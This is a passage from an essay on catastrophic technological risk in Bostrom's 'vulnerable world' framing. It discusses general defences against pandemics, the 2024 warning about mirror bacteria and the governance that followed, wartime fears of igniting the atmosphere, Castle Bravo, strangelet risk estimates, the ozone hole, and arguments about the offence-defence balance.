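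Germicidal lamps and air filters depend less on public cooperation, since they work even if people don't trust them. Ultraviolet lamps kill or disable microbes in the air above people's heads. The figures in the table come from a hospital in Peru, where Roderick Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. Newer lamps, called far-UVC, use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin or eyes, so they may be safe to shine on a whole occupied room. They have done very well in test chambers, but nobody has yet shown in a large trial that they prevent disease.

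A standard formula, the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance that a person catches an airborne infection in a shared room:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*Iqpt*/*Q*).

*I* is the number of infectious people in the room, *q* is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* is the rate at which the person breathes, *t* is the time spent there, and *Q* is the flow of clean air. If the risk is 20 per cent, doubling the clean air lowers it to about 11 per cent, and increasing it sixfold lowers the risk to just under 4 per cent. The formula has no term for the pathogen's identity. A lamp or filter that removes the microbe counts as extra clean air.

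Ultraviolet lamps protect people only where they are installed, and people also meet elsewhere. During a 1941 measles outbreak in Philadelphia, far fewer children caught the disease in schools with lamps than in schools without them. A later trial in rural New York found much less benefit, apparently because the pupils also mixed on the school bus.

Wastewater monitoring can allow an earlier response to an outbreak, though it doesn't block infection itself. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone there, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to nearly a million children. However, the scientists were looking for polio. To find a new pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in its samples and notice an unfamiliar sequence becoming more common, which costs more and may not give a clear signal until many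 people are infected.

Moulange argues that detecting engineered organisms and tracing them to their makers clearly favours defence, because it gives an attacker no help. He considers AI protein design neutral, since it can improve both vaccines and pathogens, and a neutral tool is not enough when the attacker starts ahead. Tracing would deter a government and probably most insiders, but not somebody who expects to die in the attack.

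### Could general defences close the gap?

Together, these measures might end an outbreak without a vaccine. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others (*R* = 3), and 60 per cent of infections happen in public buildings. If clean air prevents 70 per cent of those, it prevents 42 per cent of all infections and *R* falls to 1.7. If masks stop 30 per cent of the remaining infections, *R* falls to 1.2. If people also reduce their contacts by a fifth, *R* falls to 0.97 and the outbreak slowly dies out.

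The same measures would reduce an *R* of 8 to 2.6. The disease would still spread, but more slowly, so fewer people would be infected before a vaccine arrived. These percentages are guesses, and simply multiplying them is inaccurate because real measures overlap. Bengio and colleagues think that cleaner indoor air and similar steps can probably reduce biological risk, but they find little evidence on the effectiveness of measures to build resilience against AI-related harms.

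In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt raised the possibility that an attacker, or several acting independently, might release many pathogens at once. This would be a serious problem for vaccines. If each vaccine programme has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within a year, the chance that all succeed is 33 per cent for five programmes and 11 per cent for ten. The programmes would also compete for the same factories, trial volunteers and nurses.

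General defences work much better against multiple pathogens. A respirator that keeps out one airborne virus also keeps out others, so the number of pathogens matters less than how contagious the worst one is. This is why Esvelt strongly emphasises protective equipment and germicidal light. General defences also remove most of the attacker's advantage of choice, one of the four advantages RAND identified.

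Each extra pathogen still raises the chance that at least one will get past the defences. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of spreading by a route the defences don't cover, such as food or insects, the chance that at least one of five does so is 41 per cent. A pathogen that caused no symptoms for months could also infect a great many people before anybody put on a respirator.

The strongest case is therefore for general defences that can keep society running while slower ones catch up. A country with 50 million people in essential jobs could buy each of them a reusable respirator for about $1.5 billion, a twelfth of what the American vaccine programme cost. If these people kept working, hospitals, food and power would continue even if several vaccines were late. Scharfman and Strahle warn that AI can improve much faster than anyone can install physical equipment. This is a reason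 to start early, which is possible because respirators and lamps do not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming.

But no government has yet equipped a whole country in this way, and markets are unlikely to do it on their own. Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Even fewer customers would buy protection against a disease that does not exist yet. Scientists also fear that mirror bacteria could spread through soil, plants and wild animals. Respirators, lamps and filters would do little to stop this, because they protect only people, and mostly indoors.

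## Mirror bacteria: a danger identified before it was built

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and as far as anyone knows nobody is trying to make them. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards such organisms, asked the world not to create them. In most of the earlier cases, defenders began work after the weapon or disease had appeared. If these scientists are right about the timing, they began at least a decade before anyone could make mirror bacteria.

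### Molecules that do not fit

Many molecules are chiral, which means they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. The two forms have the same parts but, like a pair of hands, don't fit the same glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its parts would still fit each other, so on its own it would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied, but they would often not fit the molecules that other living things use to recognise, attack and digest bacteria.

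Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and few people worry about them. They may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The same resistance could be disastrous in mirror bacteria, which, unlike drugs, would reproduce.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Mirror bacteria have therefore never arisen naturally, so one reply to the easy-nukes story, that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, offers little reassurance about them.

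### The argument and its weak points

The scientists published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* alongside a long technical report. The paper's argument has five main premises, some worded more confidently than others.

| Premise | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory | Some nutrients have no handedness, and many natural environments contain enough of them | "Plausible" |
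| They would evade many immune defences | Immune systems rely on molecules that fit; in experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies | "Likely", though plants and invertebrates are less well studied |
| They could kill a wide range of species | Bacteria regularly get through skin and gut, and normally the immune system clears them | They "might" establish an infection, which "may be lethal" |
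| Predators would not control them | Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and other predators might not be able to eat them | Firm about viruses, less so about the rest |
| Countermeasures would not stop the spread | Nobody could deploy them throughout nature | "Very unlikely to be sufficient" |

Adamala and colleagues conclude that they "cannot rule out" mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group were sceptical at first. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

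The worst case requires all five premises. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 per cent. The combined chance would probably be higher, because several premises depend on the same failure of molecules to fit and so are not independent. Even a 3 per cent chance of killing 15 per cent of humanity amounts to nearly 40 million expected deaths. These odds are invented, but a sceptic would still have to argue either that the true odds are far lower or that mirror bacteria would bring some very large benefit.

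The premise that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems needs testing most. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Some researchers note that the sugars that help immune systems tell self from non-self already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says a laboratory could check fairly easily whether immune systems would notice mirror bacteria. The centre has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer.

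The premise about countermeasures is stronger. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that a few antibiotics without a particular handedness might work and that scientists should be able to develop vaccines for people, though these would face the same problems of speed and supply as in any pandemic. Protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible. In the invasion model, defenders would have to cover every field, forest and wild animal, so they could never reach saturation. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, but detecting it is of limited use without a way to stop it.

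Adamala and colleagues don't trust containment either. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, safeguards built into an organism can fail, and other people could repeat the work without those safeguards.

### Why the scientists could publish

Before the warning, mirror bacteria fitted Bostrom's Type 0, in which well-meaning people accidentally cause devastation. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, says that most scientists who had considered the question thought mirror life would interact little with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless. Publishing the danger makes such an accident less likely, but it also reveals a possible weapon to the apocalyptic residual.

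In the easy-nukes story, Szilard cannot explain the danger without spreading the means to cause it. The scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria in 2024 could publish more freely because no reader could yet act on what they wrote. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Secrecy would probably have failed anyway. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and adds that it would make rival countries suspicious of each other.

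The time estimate is somewhat doubtful. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still gave 10 to 30 years in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The 2024 essay's estimate of decades left out any acceleration of biology by AI, which is a large omission. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for the Secretary-General, also puts mirror bacteria at least a decade away, but warns that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so that more people could attempt it.

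### Two years of promises

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent the production of certain key components. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells.

Funders responded fairly quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had given $4 million to a group that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. By early 2026, Ireland reports, several American funders had said they would not fund attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

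Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the American security organisation NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The British government has promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

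None of this is binding. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium even on research aimed directly at mirror life, and Fady said he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not adopted one. Six months later another RAND study found that people recognised the problem but were making no concerted effort to govern the research, according to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026). A group of scientists and policy experts is drafting recommendations for governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four leaders, Chenli Liu, heads a Chinese research institute and signed the 2024 warning.

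The agreement is also less independent than the number of meetings and statements suggests. Several signatories organise discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund paid for a workshop at the US National Academies in September 2025, and the published proceedings, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record what the speakers said without endorsing it. The fund also supported a workshop in Washington the following month, which more than 125 people attended, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). It provides the staff for the Carnegie group as well. There is nothing improper about this, but these events are not separate confirmations of the danger.

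### Where to draw the line

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agrees making mirror bacteria is a very bad idea. The dispute is over how much related research to restrict.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article from April 2026, reports that he and others consider calls for a broad moratorium premature for early-stage research that might have medical benefits. Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, also favour weighing risks and benefits over a ban, according to the center's *Mirror life, artificial wombs, MAHA & chronic disease* (2025).

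Zhu's point that mirror bacteria are still far off is a good reason to let work on mirror drugs continue. But it does little to justify leaving open the goal of creating the bacteria, since scientists lose nothing today by ruling out something they cannot yet do.

The components in between are harder to judge. WHO notes that some scientists regard mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made them, but he could accept using them to make mirror molecules if nobody ever put them into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once many laboratories had mirror ribosomes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments not to create mirror bacteria, and regulating enabling technologies only after people have discussed which ones to control.

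### A ball with a texture

In Bostrom's original urn, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom admits this is too simple, and suggests imagining balls whose textures give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them.

Mirror bacteria support the modified version. A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Smith quotes the letter in *Opening remarks* (2025), delivered to the National Academies workshop, along with a 2010 magazine article that said mirror life would have no predators or diseases. The danger was foreseeable because it follows from a general fact about biology that scientists already knew. By contrast, scientists in 1933 did not yet know the physics that makes a nuclear bomb hard to build.

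But nobody followed up these clues with a thorough assessment until thirty-two years after the letter, and the American grant to build mirror cells came in the twenty-seventh year. The world was safe during that time because mirror cells are hard to make. If the work had been as easy as building a bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, someone could have finished it before anyone had studied the risk properly.

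The clue might also be misleading, and if everyone obeys the warning, nobody will ever draw this ball and see its colour. The immune experiments that Fady wants could improve the guess, because people can sometimes study a ball without drawing it, a possibility the urn metaphor leaves out. It may be harder to tell who is close to drawing it. Kalra and colleagues find few reliable signs that would show this, and think that by the first successful experiment it might be too late for any defence. They therefore want governments to act before such signs appear.

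### Why restraint was easy

Bostrom says that giving up technology holds only "limited promise" as protection. He mainly objects to halting invention in general, which he considers unrealistic and disastrous. He accepts that it can make sense to avoid particularly dangerous directions, such as laser isotope separation, so the case of mirror bacteria is consistent with his view. It also shows that people who wanted to pursue such a direction can change their minds, and persuade funders to follow, without a law or a disaster forcing them to.

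Such restraint has not yet been tested, because nobody has been able to build mirror bacteria in the two years it has lasted. A real test will come when a laboratory could succeed within a few years and would have to stop.

The number of capable laboratories will matter then, just as the number of capable people does in the model of the apocalyptic residual. If each laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of breaking the agreement, the yearly risk that at least one will break it is about 1 per cent with ten laboratories and 63 per cent with a thousand. Voluntary restraint can delay the danger while the work is difficult and expensive, but it would need help from laws and monitoring if the work became cheap.

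Restraint is also easier because mirror bacteria offer so little. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits beyond curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists can make mirror drugs without them. Like other contagious weapons, they would also be of little use to a state. A country would therefore lose almost nothing by renouncing them, whereas giving up nuclear weapons means losing a deterrent. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to commit to never developing mirror bacteria, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They still worry about anyone who rejects the science or believes that such a weapon could be controlled.

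These conditions seldom occur together. In 1939, physicists feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, so promising not to build one looked dangerous. Thousands of laboratories use synthetic DNA every day and would lose a great deal without it. AI tools for finding software flaws were already in use when people began to worry about the tools, and defenders needed them as much as attackers did.

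## Harm without an attacker: nuclear tests and the ozone layer

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria mainly feared an accident, which falls under Bostrom's Type 0. His Type 2b, in which many small harms add up, also needs no attacker. Physicists worried about a Type 0 disaster before the first nuclear test, and the gases that thinned the ozone layer came fairly close to a Type 2b one.

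### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would make the air around it extraordinarily hot. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere. If its nuclei got hot enough to fuse, they would release energy and heat the nitrogen next to them, and the reaction might then spread around the world.

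Robert Oppenheimer took the train east to discuss with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, estimated that the probability was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the bomb's makers were relying on theory when they exploded the first one in the Trinity test of July 1945. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, found the flash so much longer and brighter than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

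The calculation survives in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the following year. A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. The air loses energy mainly through X-rays from hot electrons, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three men divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would react. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6.

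The margin was thinnest at more than 100 billion degrees, while nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million. The report also estimated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to keep the reaction going. Heating the nuclei in that much air to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, compared with the about six kilograms in the Trinity bomb.

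In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction, though their superiors didn't tell them why. They found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it really has.

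The margin of safety was enormous, but the physicists confirmed its size only after they had taken the risk. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the danger had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

### The reaction nobody counted

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers of the test, called Castle Bravo, had calculated a force of 6 megatons and were confident that it would lie between 4 and 8. The bomb exploded with 15. (Accounts of the prediction vary a little. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6.)

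The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But the fastest neutrons also split lithium-7, and each split produced more tritium and released another neutron. Lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than lithium-6.

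Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

Bostrom says we were lucky that physicists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test and not the risk of igniting the atmosphere. He calls the alternative "Castle Bravissimo". If nuclear explosions could ignite the air, and this had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, all life on land and sea would have ended in 1945.

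The comparison is a little unfair to the wartime physicists. The Castle Bravo figure was a best guess, while the physicists exaggerated the danger at each uncertain step of their argument about the atmosphere, so an error of the same size would have done no harm. But the Castle Bravo designers left out a whole reaction, which is why the result fell so far outside their range. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report left one out too. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s testing had roughly doubled the atmosphere's share of it. That reaction could not start a fire, but only because of how nitrogen happens to behave.

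### Bad luck and bad coordination

As Bostrom explains, Castle Bravissimo is not quite a Type-0 case. Suppose the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. The disaster would then have been an accident in that nobody wanted it, but rivalry would have caused it. This makes the case closer to Type 2a, like the "safe first strike".

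In Bostrom's definition, a pure Type-0 vulnerability leads to disaster through bad luck, not a failure to coordinate. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to agree, because they sincerely believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Better diplomacy would therefore not help, and the only protection is for somebody to find the hidden risk first.

His clearer example is "surprising strangelets". Ordinary atomic nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have suggested that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, and if a particle collider produced a small, negatively charged lump of it, the lump might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom imagines it happening in an experiment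 that everyone had good reason to think was safe.

### When the calculation is the main risk

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, physicists tried to estimate this danger. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays have been colliding with the Moon, and with each other in space, for billions of years at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have drifted into stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. One influential paper concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

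Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do not dispute the physics. They object that a figure like this is only the chance of disaster if the argument for it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe *X*, given an argument *A*, is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* | *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed).

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Also suppose readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the report is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula multiplies these two chances to give one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure.

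| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

Even when the calculated risk is very small, making it smaller matters if everyone on Earth might die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance equals 8.

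A one-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They count around 30 steps in the strangelet argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent.

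The collider's safety reviews contained mistakes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a second team first put the risk under one set of assumptions at less than one in 5,000, and described this as "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team changed the figure to one in 50,000. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a different problem. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth and Moon had survived so long, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

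The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is their estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They more or less made up the figure of one in a thousand, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it should be for a collider. A mistake in a proof that an experiment is safe does little to make the experiment dangerous, and a critic who put the figure at one in a billion could stop worrying. But the critic would need a reason for choosing that figure, and the original calculation doesn't provide one. The formula is therefore better for showing how little reassurance a tiny number gives than for estimating the danger.

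Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way a pencil could do this, so not dropping it looks just as risky. Colliders and hydrogen bombs are different because they create conditions that are new on Earth, and somebody has described how they might go wrong.

A second, independent argument for safety gives far more assurance than extra decimal places in the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail only once in 10,000 times. The safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva combined three arguments. It argued that any black holes would evaporate at once; that if they did not, they would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped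 inside the Earth; and that if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars long ago. One of the study's two authors later cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in the assessment might be one in 10 or one in 100, so the smaller number is almost no guide to the real risk.

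### Many small harms

A Type-2b disaster can happen without an attacker and without surprising anyone. Suppose that burning a tank of fuel is worth $100 to the driver and does $200 of damage to the climate. The damage is spread over 8 billion people, so the driver's own share is a few millionths of a cent. Each driver therefore gains by burning the fuel, although they would all be better off if nobody did.

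Real global warming is a problem of this kind, but Bostrom does not count it as a black ball. When he wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100 if little was done to limit it. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which the same emissions would cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases might have built up for decades with no obvious effect before temperatures rose sharply. For warming to be a black ball, he adds, the world might also have to lack any way of cooling the planet artificially. None of these changes would make people more reckless or selfish than they are now.

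### A very safe refrigerant

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed an unusually safe invention. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were poisonous, and methyl chloride, which could also catch fire. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and they hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers later put them into spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids too. By 1972, according to the American company DuPont, the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year.

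The trouble came from their stability. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

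Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, published this warning in 1974. Rowland recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) that he sent an early copy to the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to Stockholm that April to lecture on it. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but progress then stalled. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* blames a powerful industry lobby and the Reagan administration. Predictions of ozone loss also kept rising and falling as chemists improved their models, which helped anyone who wanted to delay action.

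In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half the ozone above its stations was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, and Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains why. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound in two compounds that do not destroy ozone. Below about −80°C, however, ice particles form, and the two compounds react with each other on the ice to release chlorine gas. When the sun returns after the polar winter, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The models had omitted the reactions on ice, much as the designers of Castle Bravo had omitted lithium-7 from their calculations.

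The damage also grew faster than the pollution. In the Antarctic version of the cycle, two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) have to meet, so the rate of ozone loss depends on the square of their concentration. When chlorine grew by 4 per cent a year, the rate of ozone loss grew by about 8 per cent a year. When chlorine reached six times its natural level, ozone loss was 36 times as fast.

### What counted as defence

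The defence against CFCs consisted of measurement, substitutes and an agreement. The British scientists had been measuring Antarctic ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone had reason to worry about it, so they could recognise the change. Within about two years of their report, researchers had shown that CFCs were responsible. In September 1987, before that work was complete, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Chemical companies developed replacements, and a fund financed by rich countries has spent more than $4 billion helping poorer ones switch.

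The treaty came 13 years after the first warning and two years after the discovery of the hole. The ozone layer is taking much longer to recover, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Some people could still profit from breaking the rules. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although official production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The agreement kept working partly because scientists could detect cheating with measuring stations.

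Carbon dioxide emissions have been much harder to cut. Governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992, and more than thirty years later the world still emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. CFC production peaked at around a million tonnes a year, most of it from a few dozen factories belonging to companies that could also sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from the energy supply of almost every household and business on Earth, and for most of the period since 1992 the alternatives cost more.

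The two problems also gave governments different incentives. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost their country about $21 billion and save it trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained a great deal even if it had acted alone. A state that cuts its carbon emissions needs other countries' help much more, because it pays the whole cost and receives a small part of the benefit. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so they had little to gain by refusing to join. The ozone treaty therefore shows that states can deal with a Type-2b problem when the costs are low and the largest polluter wants to act. It is weaker evidence about what they would do when acting is expensive and each state can hope that the others will do it, as with carbon dioxide.

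### If industry had chosen bromine

Bromine is a close chemical relative of chlorine but destroys ozone far more efficiently, by a ratio of 45 to one according to Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010). The bromine versions of the two protective compounds also break apart easily, so bromine can attack ozone without polar ice. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen said that if industry had developed bromine compounds in place of CFCs, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. This would probably have happened before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to make the crucial measurements. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

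If bromine is 45 times as destructive as chlorine, a hole like that of 1985 would need only a forty-fifth of the amount, or about five and a half fewer doublings. CFC production doubled every five or six years between 1950 and 1970. If the quantity in the stratosphere had doubled every six years throughout, bromine would have reached the dangerous level roughly 33 years earlier, around 1952. The British Antarctic measurements began in 1956, so the scientists might never have seen a normal spring to compare with the damaged ones.

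Mother Jones describes DuPont's use of chlorine as pure chance, which goes a bit far. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive, so industry had a commercial reason to prefer chlorine. But that reason had nothing to do with ozone, and before 1974 nobody had suggested one that did. Until then CFCs were a hidden risk, as in Type 0. After the 1974 warning they became a Type-2b problem, because everyone could know about the harm and still find the gases convenient. Most of the damage from chlorine came after the warning, when governments could respond to it, whereas bromine would have done most of its damage earlier.

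It is hard to say whether that would have devastated civilisation by Bostrom's definition. The closest evidence is a simulation that Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA published in 2009, in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year without any treaty. By 2065, two-thirds of the world's ozone had gone, and fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun. Crops and sea life would also suffer, though the study did not estimate deaths. People could have stopped making the compounds once they understood the cause, but the gases already in the air would have kept destroying ozone for years.

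## The argument that the balance rarely changes

Luck played a part in several of these cases, including industry's choice of chlorine. But the same history can be read more optimistically, since attackers have gained an advantage many times and civilisation has survived. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that technology has transformed war, computing and biology without changing the offence-defence balance much. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects the next technology, including AI, to be different.

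### Three records of stability

Tabarrok's main evidence is the death rate from war. In his chart, which covers 1400 to 2013, the rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. The share of humanity dying in war was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. He says no invention has pushed the rate far outside the range it had already covered by 1650.

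His second example is cyber security. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware threaten only a small part of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. Someone in the 1970s who heard that a lone criminal would one day have more computing power than IBM had ever produced might well have expected chaos.

The third record is of biological attacks. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, but Tabarrok sees no change in how often these attacks happen or how much harm they do.

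The biological record is the weakest evidence. Sequencing only reads DNA, whereas an attacker also has to make a pathogen, grow it and release it, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at this practical work. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* at the forum LessWrong points out that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years, and that a fall in price from a thousand times too expensive to a hundred times too expensive would not have helped a terrorist. Biological attacks are also so rare that no one could tell if their rate doubled.

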